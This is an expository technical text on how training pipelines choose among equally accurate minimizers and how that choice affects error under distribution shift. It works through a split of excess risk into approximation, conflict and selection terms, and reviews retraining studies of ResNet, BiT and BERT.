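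Even a precisely known preference may not single out one minimizer. Park and colleagues study a norm for networks with one hidden layer that ignores the bias terms, the constants added inside each unit. For a function of one variable that is flat at some point, this norm is the total amount by which its slope changes. Suppose the data require f(x) = |x| wherever |x| ≥ 1 but include no points between −1 and 1. The slope must change from −1 to 1, so the norm is at least 2, and every convex function that fits the data has a norm of 2. These functions can take any value from 0 to 1 at x = 0. If the norm also counts the bias terms, as in work by Boursier and Flammarion (2023), minimizing it requires the slope to change as close to x = 0 as possible, and the only solution is |x|. This small change to the norm therefore determines the predictions between −1 and 1, where there are no training data.

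### Optimizer or architecture?

The architecture and its loss function seem to matter more than the particular optimizer. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* describes training one image network with eleven gradient-based methods and two that use no gradients, and all of them generalized far better than a linear model. If gradient descent were the main reason training finds minimizers that generalize well, other ways of finding an exact fit should have generalized worse.

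*Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) compared stochastic gradient descent with guess and check, the random-draw method that Wilson cites. Both methods were used to train LeNet, a small image classifier with more than 10,000 weights, to separate two classes of MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 using between 2 and 32 training images. They reached similar test accuracy. Chiang and colleagues explained this with the *volume hypothesis*, the view Wilson also takes, that exact fits which generalize well take up far more of the weight space than those which don't.

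Chiang's slides for the work, *Loss landscape is all you need*, explain that this comparison groups networks by their training loss after rescaling the weights, and that gradient descent would do far better without the grouping. Guess and check mostly finds networks with a higher rescaled loss, which classify the training images correctly by a small margin.

*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) also found a problem with how Chiang and colleagues chose the starting weights. They drew each one uniformly from −1 to 1, which produces large outputs. Once such a network classifies every training image correctly, its loss and gradients are already close to zero, so training effectively stops before the margin can grow. With these starting weights and 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, average test accuracy was 83.6% for gradient descent and 82.8%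 for guess and check. With standard, smaller starting weights, gradient descent reached 96.3%, while guess and check did not change, because rescaling all the weights in a layer of this network doesn't affect its classifications. When Peleg and Hein started gradient descent from networks that guess and check had found, it improved nearly all of them.

They also varied the size of the network. Extra width improved gradient descent but left guess and check about the same, which suggests that the benefit of width comes from the optimizer. Extra depth made guess and check worse and either worsened gradient descent or left it unchanged, so they attribute the effect of depth to the architecture. These tests all used at most 32 training images, because the compute needed for guess and check rises exponentially with the number of images.

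*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) compares probabilities of individual functions instead of average accuracies. Two networks counted as the same function if they gave the same labels to a fixed test set. For each experiment, the researchers trained between 10,000 and a million networks from different starting weights and recorded how often each function appeared. They then estimated the probability of the same functions among randomly drawn networks that fit the training data. The two sets of probabilities correlated closely across several architectures and datasets, and both favoured simple functions with low error. Mingard and colleagues concluded that this preference comes mainly from the architecture and that the optimizer has a secondary effect.

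Mingard and colleagues' estimate for random networks relies on an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and Peleg and Hein object that this approximation does not apply to practical ones. In most runs, Mingard and colleagues also stopped training after the first epoch (one pass through the training data) in which the network made no training errors. Stopping then gives the optimizer little time to increase the margin, so the results may understate the optimizer's influence.

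### Larger training sets

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suggest that the two sides disagree partly because they used training sets of different sizes. Yang and colleagues (2026) had found that, with plenty of data, typical exact fits often do about as well as networks trained by gradient descent. Pakman and colleagues tested intermediate sizes of 30, 300 and 600 training images from all ten classes of MNIST or Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing).

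Guess and check would have taken far too long at these sizes, so they used a method from statistical physics. It walks randomly through the weight settings, flipping a few weights at a time, and becomes less likely to return to combinations of training and test accuracy that it has visited often. Once it visits all combinations about equally often, the accumulated adjustments to these probabilities show how many weight settings produce each combination. They restricted every weight to +1 or −1 to make this feasible, but the longest runs still took more than 600 hours. The table gives test accuracy in percent for the smallest of their three networks, which has about 76,000 weights.

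| Dataset | Training images | Typical random exact fit | Gradient descent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 30.2 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 16.6 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 13.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 27.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 14.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 9.1 |

The gap was narrower at 600 images than at 30 in every configuration, but most of the change came before 300. Between 300 and 600 images, the gap widened in one of six configurations for full gradient descent and in three of six for the stochastic version. At 600 images, full gradient descent was still ahead by 5.4 to 13.5 percentage points.

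The conclusion also depends on how one measures the gap. On MNIST with the smallest network, the random fits made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 training images and 2.2 times as many with 600. This ratio rose for all three networks on MNIST and fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST. The evidence so far supports a large effect of the architecture, since even the random fits classify most test images correctly with 300 training images. It also supports an additional effect of the optimizer, and it does not show that this effect disappears in large networks with ordinary weights.

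Pakman and colleagues also point out that whether a network generalizes well depends on the test distribution, so the training set alone does not determine how much of the space of exact fits is "good." The accuracy comparisons above used ordinary test images, so they measure accuracy only under P, not under a shifted distribution.

### Systematic and random selection

The optimizer, the architecture, the units of the inputs and the distribution of starting weights are the same in every run of a training pipeline. Their effect on which minimizer training returns is the *systematic* part of selection. The *random* part comes from the seed, the number that determines the actual starting weights and the order of the examples.

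In the one-example regression, suppose the seed determines the starting weights, which are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Gradient descent then ends at (1,2) plus the part of the starting weights at right angles to (1,2). Across seeds, the prediction on the input (2,1) has a mean of 4 and a variance of 1.8, or a standard deviation of about 1.34. Suppose the true weights are (3,1), which also fit the training example exactly and give 7 on (2,1). The expected squared error is then (7 − 4)² + 1.8 = 10.8. Averaging the predictions of many runs would remove the random part, 1.8, and leave the systematic part, 9.

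A developer who retrained this model with a hundred seeds would see predictions scattered around 4, with no sign that the correct answer is 7, because differences between seeds measure only the random part. In the maximum-margin case, fully converged runs all have the same direction, so the random part is zero, but the shared classifier can still be wrong under Q.

Neural networks have both parts. In the experiments by Mingard and colleagues, the pipeline fixes the probability that training returns each function, and each run is a random draw from that distribution. Changing the optimizer altered the distribution slightly. Changing the batch size (the number of examples per update) also altered it, though a change in learning rate could compensate. Pakman and colleagues found that the test accuracies of random exact fits cluster more tightly as the training set grows. Which fit is drawn therefore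 matters less for accuracy under P, but accuracy under Q may still vary widely among these fits.

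## How can the choice among minimizers be written as a fourth term?

Predictors that are equally accurate under P can differ in accuracy under Q, so the choice among them can add to a model's risk after deployment. But sometimes every predictor that does well under P does badly under Q, and then the loss doesn't depend on which one training returns. Measuring the effect of the choice requires separating these two cases.

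### Structural and underspecified failure

D'Amour and colleagues call a failure *structural* when good performance under P conflicts with good behavior in deployment. Their example is a neural network for diagnosing skin lesions, which Winkler and colleagues (2019) found to rely strongly on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn the ink around lesions they judged to be cancerous. Because that judgment may have used information missing from the image, the most accurate predictor under P has to use the ink. In deployment the network helps make the diagnosis, so doctors will usually not have drawn the ink yet.

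Suppose F contains only two rules. One uses the presence of ink to classify lesions and is wrong on 5% of cases under P. The other uses the lesion's appearance and is wrong on 10%. When there is no ink, the ink rule classifies every lesion as harmless, so if half of them are cancerous it is wrong on 50% of cases, while the lesion rule is still wrong on 10%. More data or longer training would only make training more likely to return the ink rule, because it has the lower error under P.

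In an *underspecified* failure, F contains a predictor that does well under both distributions, but data from P do not distinguish it from others that do well only under P. If one predictor of each kind were wrong on 5% of cases under P, training could return either one. D'Amour and colleagues argue that this is often the case in perception problems, where the relevant features of the input are enough to recover the label with high certainty.

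D'Amour and colleagues distinguish structural failures from underspecification by retraining. If a failure is structural, identically trained predictors should have the same defects, so differences between them in deployment are a sign of underspecification. Finding no differences is much weaker evidence against it, because retraining with new seeds does not reveal the systematic part of selection. The definition of the selection term therefore should not depend on differences between runs.

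### Excess risk under Q in three parts

Let τ be the excess risk of the trained predictor f̂ over the best predictor in F, both measured under P:

τ = R_P(f̂) − R_P(f_F)

The *near-optimal set* S contains every predictor in F whose risk under P is at most R_P(f_F) + τ. D'Amour and colleagues write this set as F* and do not fix a tolerance. Other researchers call it the *Rashomon set*. Let f_Q be the best predictor in F under Q, let f_S be the best predictor in S under Q, and let f_Bayes now stand for the best possible predictor under Q. Then

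R_Q(f̂) − R_Q(f_Bayes) = [R_Q(f_Q) − R_Q(f_Bayes)] + [R_Q(f_S) − R_Q(f_Q)] + [R_Q(f̂) − R_Q(f_S)]

The brackets are the approximation error on Q, the *conflict term* and the *selection term*. The conflict term is the extra risk that even the best near-optimal predictor has under Q. The selection term is the extra risk from returning f̂ instead of that predictor. If no predictor attains one of these minima, the greatest lower bound can replace it.

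None of the three parts can be negative. The approximation error compares f_Q with the best possible predictor. The conflict term compares the best of S with the best of F, which is at least as good because S is part of F. The selection term compares f̂ with the best of S, which is at least as good because the choice of τ guarantees that f̂ is in S.

Estimation and optimization error add up to exactly R_P(f̂) − R_P(f_F), so they enter through τ. In the decomposition under shift, they determine how large S is instead of appearing as separate terms. If Q equals P, f_S is the same as f_F, the conflict term is zero and the selection term equals τ, so the identity reduces to the classical one. Under shift, the selection term can be much larger than τ, and it can stay large when τ is zero.

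Under *covariate shift*, the inputs are distributed differently under Q than under P, but each input has the same distribution of labels. If F also contains a predictor that is the best possible one at every input, the conflict term is zero. That predictor has the lowest possible risk under both distributions, so it belongs to S and the approximation error on Q is also zero. All the excess risk is then selection. A positive conflict term therefore requires either misspecification or a change in how labels depend on inputs. The ink example involves such a change, since an unmarked lesion is usually harmless under P but cancerous half the time under Q.

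### Published relatives

No published work appears to state this identity, though several results come close. It is constructed from D'Amour and colleagues' near-optimal set, and the algebra is as simple as in the classical case.

*Help Me Help You* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2024) studies how data from P can help prediction under Q. It uses the same near-optimal set and defines the *weak modulus* δ(ε) as the highest excess risk under Q, relative to the best predictor in F, among predictors whose risk under P is within ε of the best. As ε goes to zero, the lowest excess risk under Q in this set approaches the *lower pivot*, and the highest approaches the *upper pivot*. The lower pivot is essentially the conflict term at zero tolerance. The selection term is at most δ(τ) minus the conflict term. But the modulus describes only the worst predictor in the set, which may not be the one a particular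 pipeline returns.

An additive split of measured errors comes from Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*. They divide a network into a feature extractor and a final classifier, keep the trained extractor fixed, and compare several classifiers on top of it. Their split starts from the training error and adds three differences:

- the test error of the best classifier for the test data, minus the training error;
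- the test error of the best classifier for training and test data combined, minus that of the best classifier for the test data;
- the test error of the trained classifier, minus that of the best combined classifier.

The last two differences resemble conflict and selection, but they cover only the choice of final classifier, so a bad choice of features counts as part of the first difference. They can also be negative, because the comparison classifier does not have to be near-optimal under P and has to be estimated. On Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from different hospitals, Galstyan and colleagues fixed a feature extractor pretrained on other images. On the test hospital, the best combined classifier had an estimated error of 0.062, compared with 0.070 for ordinary training without weight decay. On the validation hospital, the supposedly best classifier had an estimated error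 of 0.123, worse than the 0.097 from training.

*Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2024) treats the choice as random. It starts with the distribution of out-of-domain error over all parameter settings with zero error on the training domain, counting each setting equally. Multiplying this distribution by a weight that represents implicit bias gives the whole distribution of R_Q(f̂) over runs of stochastic gradient descent, without subtracting the error of the best member of the set.

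Some recent decompositions still have no separate term for the choice among minimizers. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) splits the error of classifiers that may decline to answer. It groups optimization error with distribution shift as "residual slack", which better engineering can reduce.

### Example A: selection without misspecification

Suppose the label is always y = x_1, and the features x_1 and x_2 are equal under P. Let F be all linear predictors w_1x_1 + w_2x_2, and let the loss be squared error. Every pair of weights with w_1 + w_2 = 1 has zero risk under P. Every training input is a multiple of (1,1), so gradient descent from (0,0) moves only along that direction and ends at (1/2, 1/2).

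Suppose the features are independent under Q, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The trained predictor's error is x_1 − (x_1 + x_2)/2 = (x_1 − x_2)/2, so its risk is (1 + 1)/4 = 1/2. The weights (1,0) have zero risk under both distributions, so the approximation error and the conflict term are zero, and the selection term is 1/2.

Changing the units of x_2 makes this worse. If x_2 is multiplied by 10 before training, every training input is a multiple of (1,10), and descent from zero ends at weights of 1/101 on x_1 and 10/101 on the rescaled feature. In the original units, the weights are 1/101 and 100/101. The risk under Q is 2 · (100/101)², or about 1.96, almost twice the risk of always predicting zero. The rescaling does not change the risk under P.

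More data from P does not help, because every new example has x_1 = x_2 and leaves the same line of solutions. In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) make a similar point about language models by distinguishing the interpolation regime, where the training loss has many minimizers, from a "saturation regime", where the test loss does too. In the saturation regime, even unlimited data from P cannot determine how the model behaves on inputs that have zero probability under P. In Example A, such inputs make up almost all of Q. *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (2024) studies other cases where part of the domain is absent from training.

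A single noiseless labelled example from Q with x_1 ≠ x_2 rules out every solution on the line except (1,0). Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, turn this idea into a training method. They train one network with several output heads, each of which must fit the labels from P, while pushing the heads' predictions on unlabelled inputs from Q to be nearly statistically independent. They then request labels for the inputs on which the heads disagree most, and keep the head that predicts these labels most accurately. In experiments where a spurious feature predicted every training label, this method with 4 labels from Q did better than two fine-tuning methods with 128. It works only if one of the heads has learned the right rule, and it requires unlabelled inputs from Q during training.

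### Example B: misspecification without selection

The parabola from the first section is the opposite case. Let y = x², let F be all straight lines, and let x be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 under P and from 1 to 2 under Q. With unlimited data and computing time, training returns the best line under P, x − 1/6. Then τ is zero and S contains only that line, so the selection term is zero.

The best line under Q is 3x − 13/6, with a risk of 1/180. The trained line's risk under Q is 241/180, so the conflict term is 240/180 = 4/3.

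| Example | Approximation error on Q | Conflict term | Selection term |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, equal units | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| A, x_2 multiplied by 10 | 0 | 0 | about 1.96 |
| B | 1/180 | 4/3 | 0 |

The approximation error is only 1/180 on either interval because a straight line fits each piece of the parabola well, but no single line fits both. Almost all the error from misspecification is therefore in the conflict term, which is 240 times as large as the approximation error. A developer who measured only how well the class can fit each distribution separately would miss this error.

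Lee and colleagues define their near-optimal set differently, as all predictors whose risk is at most ε. When lines are fitted to a parabola, as in the example, that set is empty for every ε below 1/180. Hanneke and Kpotufe measure the tolerance from the risk of the best predictor in F, which keeps the set non-empty when the class is misspecified.

### When a small risk under P guarantees a small risk under Q

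In both examples, Q's inputs lie where P has none. A simple bound shows how much overlap between the distributions helps under covariate shift. Let e(x) be the expected loss of f̂ at input x minus the lowest expected loss any prediction could achieve there. e(x) is never negative, and it is the same under P and Q because the distribution of labels at each input is the same under both. The excess risk under either distribution is the average of e(x) over that distribution's inputs.

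Let p and q be the densities of the inputs. If q(x) is at most C times p(x) at every x, then

R_Q(f̂) − R_Q(f_Bayes) = ∫ e(x) q(x) dx ≤ C ∫ e(x) p(x) dx = C · [R_P(f̂) − R_P(f_Bayes)]

The excess risk under Q, which includes all three terms, is at most C times the excess risk under P. If F contains the best possible predictor, the excess risk under P is τ, so the selection term is at most Cτ. More data and better optimization then reduce the selection term too, as long as they reduce τ. If F is misspecified, the bound is C times the sum of τ and the approximation error under P, so it does not go to zero even when τ does.

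Suppose instead that Q in the parabola example is uniform on the interval from 0.9 to 1. Then C is 10, and the bound on the excess risk of the line x − 1/6 is 10/180, or about 0.056. The line's actual risk under Q is about 0.015. In Examples A and B no finite C exists, so the bound does not limit the excess risk.

The bound can become very loose for high-dimensional inputs even when every feature shifts only slightly. If an input has 100 independent features and the density ratio of each can reach 1.1, C is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. The bound is therefore often useless for images with thousands of pixels. The risk may still be low, but small shifts in each feature don't guarantee that.

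For linear regression, a bound that Hanneke and Kpotufe restate from earlier work replaces C with the variance of predictions under Q divided by their variance under P, taken in the direction in weight space where this ratio is largest. If the best linear predictor is the same under both distributions, this ratio times the excess risk under P bounds the excess risk under Q. Suppose that under P, x_2 in Example A is x_1 plus independent noise with variance 0.01, instead of an exact copy of x_1. The weights (1/2, 1/2) now have a risk of 0.0025 under P and still 0.5 under Q. The ratio of variances is about 200.5, so the bound is almost exact here.

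In this version, (1,0) is the only minimizer under P, so gradient descent would find it with enough data and training time. But with a step size of 0.1, descent from zero gets close to (1/2, 1/2) within a few dozen steps, then needs about 700 steps to halve the remaining distance to (1,0). If a developer stops early, the optimization error under P is negligible, but the corresponding selection term under Q is about 0.5.

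A different guarantee applies when the shift is small. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that near-optimal models remain near-optimal after a small covariate shift, with a slightly looser tolerance. A related bound follows from the definition of risk. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and the probability of any event differs by at most v between P and Q, every predictor's risk changes by at most v. A predictor within τ of the best in F under P is then within τ + 2v of the best under Q, so conflict and selection together cannot exceed τ + 2v. If 5% of deployment data come from a new source and the rest from P, v is at most 0.05 and the two terms add up to at most τ + 0.1.

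### Does the split depend on the tolerance?

The division between conflict and selection can depend strongly on the tolerance, which critics could call arbitrary. If training in Example B returns the line 0.9x, as it did in the first section when given two examples, its excess risk over the best line is about 0.0144 under P and 1.33 under Q. The table shows how that 1.33 divides at different tolerances.

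| Tolerance under P | Conflict term | Selection term |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 0.00 |
| 0.0144 (the trained line's own excess risk) | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 1.26 |
| 4/3 | 0 | 1.33 |

At zero tolerance, the conflict term makes up nearly all of the excess risk. At a tolerance of 0.0144, the selection term makes up more than half of it, because the line 1.405x − 0.342 has the same risk under P as 0.9x but a risk of 0.54 under Q instead of 1.34. Raising the tolerance adds members to S, which can only lower the conflict term and raise the selection term.

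The trained predictor's own excess risk is still a good choice of tolerance because it is the smallest value for which f̂ belongs to S. With a smaller tolerance, f̂ might do better under Q than every member of S, which would make the selection term negative. A larger one would add a penalty to the selection term for not returning a predictor that looks worse than f̂ under P. In the ink example, the whole failure would count as selection if the tolerance were above five percentage points, although no developer would choose the lesion rule on the evidence from P.

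Nobody can observe this tolerance, because it depends on the true risks under P. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) uses a threshold that a developer can compute. It takes the most accurate of 50 trained models and finds the smallest drop in accuracy that a statistical test would detect with the available validation and test samples. Models that fall short of the best by less than this drop count as equally good. For a classifier with 90% accuracy, the margin of error is about 1.9 percentage points with 1,000 test cases and 0.2 with 100,000. A larger test set therefore lowers the tolerance, so error measured as selection can become conflict even if the models and the shift stay the same. Any estimate of the selection term should be reported with its tolerance, and comparisons between pipelines should use the same tolerance.

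### Does a larger class turn misspecification into underspecification?

Suppose the designer in Example B replaces straight lines with all continuous functions and again has unlimited data from P. The approximation error and the conflict term are now both zero, because x² is in the class. But the data determine the function only between 0 and 1. A function that follows x² up to 1 and then continues as the straight line 2x − 1 has a risk of 0.2 under Q, while one that follows x² up to 1 and then stays at 1 has a risk of about 2.53. Both risks come entirely from the selection term.

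The class of all quadratic functions lies between these two. It contains x², and no other quadratic agrees with x² on the interval from 0 to 1, so training finds the right function and all three terms are zero. Enlarging the class to include all quadratics therefore removed the conflict term, and the selection problem appeared only when the class was enlarged further.

This dependence on F makes sense when the designer actually chooses F, because the terms have different remedies. If F is the class of straight lines, choosing differently among near-optimal predictors wouldn't help, so the designer has to change the class or the data. If F is the class of continuous functions, it already contains the right answer, and the designer needs a better rule for choosing.

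The objection is stronger, however, for large neural networks. If F is rich enough to contain the true rule and the shift is a covariate shift, all of the excess risk under Q is selection by definition. The claim that selection dominates would then be true without any experiment, and it would not show that any practical change in training could recover the lost accuracy.

### Is implicit bias just a smaller class?

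We can also describe a pipeline by its effective class, the set of predictors it can return. In Example A, descent from zero can only reach weights that are multiples of (1,1), so the effective class consists of the predictors c(x_1 + x_2). The best value of c is 1/2 under both P and Q, and the resulting predictor has risk 1/2 under Q. The selection term is now zero and the approximation error on Q is 1/2, so what was underspecification now counts as misspecification, although the predictions are the same. With x_2 multiplied by 10, the excess risk of 1.96 splits into an approximation error of about 1.00 and a conflict term of about 0.96.

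Such redescriptions can be useful. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) treats the trained weights as if they minimized the training loss plus a penalty, and estimates that penalty. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) bounds error under distribution shift using an unproven assumption. The paper defends this assumption partly by noting that it needs to hold only for the very small subset of classifiers that stochastic gradient descent can find in practice.

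But an effective class depends on the training data, so it is not a hypothesis class in the usual sense. If we add one example with x = (1,2) and y = 1 to the training set in Example A, descent from zero can move in every direction and converges to (1,0). The effective class grows from the multiples of (1,1) to all linear predictors, although the model and optimizer are the same. Calling the original failure misspecification would suggest that the designer needed a more expressive model, but a more expressive model would not have helped.

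The objection does identify a weakness in the comparison with f_S. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) considers all 2^N ways of assigning one of two labels to N people and notes that regular training may be unable to reach some of the near-optimal ones. If f_S is such a predictor, part of the selection term measures a gap that no known training method can close. Let f_R be the best predictor under Q among those members of S that some available method can return, including the method that produced f̂. The selection term then splits into two non-negative parts:

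R_Q(f̂) − R_Q(f_S) = [R_Q(f̂) − R_Q(f_R)] + [R_Q(f_R) − R_Q(f_S)]

Choosing differently among existing methods could avoid only the loss in the first bracket. Varma and Hassibi similarly compared exact fits under P with the best one that any potential in their family could produce. For neural networks, researchers can retrain with other seeds, optimizers or data orders. If the best result they find is as accurate under P as f̂, it gives a lower bound on the first bracket.

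In Example A, nearly all of the selection term is avoidable in this sense. Dividing x_2 by 10 before training lowers the risk under Q from 0.5 to about 0.0002. Dividing x_1 by 10 instead raises it to 1.96. The developer could not determine which feature to divide from any amount of data from P.

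## How differently do equally accurate models behave under distribution shift?

The selection term can be large only if predictors with similar risk under P have very different risks under Q. Researchers have looked for such predictors by running the same training pipeline many times, changing only the seed, and testing the resulting models on shifted data. The models' accuracy on that data differed by a fraction of a percentage point in some experiments and by more than sixty points in others.

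### Retraining image classifiers

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet with different random seeds. After confirming that the copies were about equally accurate on ordinary test images, they ran *stress tests*, which use images that differ from the training data in a chosen way. One, ImageNet-C, applies corruptions such as pixelation to the ordinary test images. Another, ObjectNet, contains new photographs of familiar kinds of objects in varied settings and positions.

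They also tested BiT, a larger network that its developers had pretrained on a much bigger collection of images. All 30 BiT runs started from the same pretrained network, so they differ only in the final stage of training, on ImageNet. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets. The corruptions are at their highest intensity.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
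|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

For ResNet-50, the spread in accuracy across runs is more than twenty times as large on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, but only about twice as large on ObjectNet. BiT, a larger model with more pretraining, loses less accuracy under shift and is far more accurate than ResNet-50 under every shift, but its accuracy varies more across runs on images with altered contrast and on ObjectNet.

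The 0.2-point spread on ObjectNet is larger than chance alone would usually produce (p = 0.002). D'Amour and colleagues tested this by comparing it with the spread expected if errors fell at random among the 50 models. The spread on ordinary ImageNet images was consistent with chance (p = 0.203).

Models with similar accuracy can also differ in many of their individual predictions. On average, two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on 24.5% of the ordinary images from ObjectNet's classes and 50.9% of the ObjectNet images. Their accuracies stay close because each model gets some images right that the other gets wrong, and because two different wrong answers count the same. The selection term compares average losses, so it doesn't measure these disagreements, which matter to anyone who depends on a particular prediction.

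Retraining had similar effects on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained it five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to work out which noun a pronoun refers to. Accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%, but the correlation between a model's gender associations for occupations and the real share of women in those occupations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Accuracy was nearly uncorrelated with how strongly a model relied on gender (rank correlation 0.08).

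The evidence from medical imaging is weaker because the test groups were small. Ten copies of a model that detects eye disease varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on ordinary test images, and the difference in sample size did not easily explain this. Ten copies of a model for skin conditions varied more within some skin types than overall. The extra variation was largely consistent with sampling noise for one of these types (p = 0.29) but looked more systematic for another (p = 0.03).

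### Arbitrary choices other than the seed

D'Amour and colleagues also built 1,000 *polygenic risk scores*, linear models that predict a trait from genetic variants, in this case pressure inside the eye. Many variants are so strongly correlated that they carry almost the same information, so researchers usually group them into clusters and keep one variant from each. The scores differed in which variants they used, not in their seed.

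All the scores did about equally well on British test data but varied much more on people the study classed as "non-British". The rank correlation between performance in the two groups was 0.135, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.070 to 0.20, so a score's rank on the British data poorly predicts its rank on the other group. A standard rule for choosing variants did slightly better than random choices on the British data and no better on the non-British data. This is close to Example A in the previous section, where two features were equal under P and independent under Q.

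In another of their examples, the hypothesis class is correct by construction, so there is no misspecification. They simulated an epidemic with a standard model that has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D, so early data determine only that difference. A growth rate of 0.1 per day, for instance, fits both β = 0.2 with D = 10 and β = 0.6 with D = 2. At the peak, about 15% of the population is infected in the first case and about 1.5% in the second.

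Gradient descent produced different forecasts depending on the starting value of D. Drawing the starting values from a different distribution also changed the distribution of forecasts.

### How much of the spread is luck?

Two models with the same risk can score differently on a finite test set, because it may by chance contain more of the cases that one of them gets right. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) estimated how much of the spread in scores between seeds comes from differences in risk.

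Jordan trained a small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10. Test accuracy averaged 94.42%, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. But when Jordan split the test images into two halves, the top quarter of runs on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so the best runs' advantage came mostly from chance success on particular images.

The correction for luck uses the covariance between errors on different images. If some runs are better than others, they do better on many images, so errors on different images tend to occur in the same runs. If the runs differ only by luck, errors on different images are independent. For example, 36.2% of the runs classified one CIFAR-10 image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and 21.83% did.

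Let e_i be 1 if a run misclassifies test image i and 0 if it does not. The test error is the average of e_i over n images, so its variance across runs is

Var(test error) = (1/n²) · [ Σ Var(e_i) + Σ Cov(e_i, e_j) ]

where the second sum covers all ordered pairs of different images. The risk is the average error over the whole distribution. Its variance across runs therefore equals the expected covariance between the errors on two independently drawn images. The average covariance in the test set is an unbiased estimate of this, and solving the equation for that average gives

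estimated Var(risk) = n/(n − 1) · [ Var(test error) − (1/n²) · Σ Var(e_i) ]

The subtracted term is the variance that independent errors alone would produce. In the CIFAR-10 runs, the standard deviation of the test error was 0.149 points, and independent errors would give 0.145. The true standard deviation is therefore about √(0.149² − 0.145²), or 0.034 points. Jordan reports 0.033, from unrounded figures.

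Jordan then trained ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, on ImageNet 1,000 times and applied the same correction to five test sets. ImageNet-V2 is a new test set intended to match the original. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch contain many sketch-like images.

| Test set | True standard deviation across seeds (points) |
|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet | 0.179 |
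| ImageNet-R | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257 |

On ImageNet, the uncorrected standard deviation was 0.118 points, and only about 8% of the observed variance was real. The true spread on ImageNet-Sketch is more than seven times as large as on ImageNet. Differences in ImageNet accuracy are too small to explain the spread on ImageNet-Sketch. Even if each point of difference on ImageNet led to a two-point difference on ImageNet-Sketch, they would explain a standard deviation of only about 0.07 points.

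Across the 1,000 runs, ordinary accuracy explained less than 1% of the variance in accuracy on each of the other test sets. This figure understates the relationship, because about 92% of the variance in ordinary accuracy is luck on one set of images, which cannot predict accuracy on another. Without that luck, ordinary accuracy could explain around 12% of the variance, or somewhat more. The weak correlations that D'Amour and colleagues found among their ResNet-50 copies have the same problem.

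Comparing two shifted test sets is more informative, because more of the spread in accuracy on each reflects real differences between the networks. Accuracy on ImageNet-R explained 14% of the variance in accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, while accuracy on ObjectNet explained only 0.1% of it, so a seed that produces a network good at classifying drawings does not produce a generally robust one.

Fixing the seed would not make the choice of model less arbitrary. Jordan multiplied one starting weight by 1.001 and changed nothing else. After 128 epochs on CIFAR-10, the altered and unaltered networks disagreed on 5.14% of the test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with different seeds.

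For problems with two classes, Jordan derives a rule of thumb for the chance variation in test scores between training runs. It assumes that the runs are calibrated as a group, so that of the images that 30% of runs label positive, for example, about 30% are positive. The variance is then about the error rate divided by 2n, where n is the number of test cases. With an error rate of 10% and 1,000 test cases, the standard deviation is about 0.7 points, so a one-point gap between two seeds is unremarkable.

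Some pipelines produce real differences in accuracy between runs on ordinary data. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases. The true standard deviation of accuracy across runs was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger one. Runs of the larger model are often not equally accurate under P, and a large enough validation set could be used to identify the bad ones, so their spread is poor evidence about the choice among near-optimal predictors.

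### BERT and word order

The differences between seeds can be much larger in language tasks. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 runs started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top. Their accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average.

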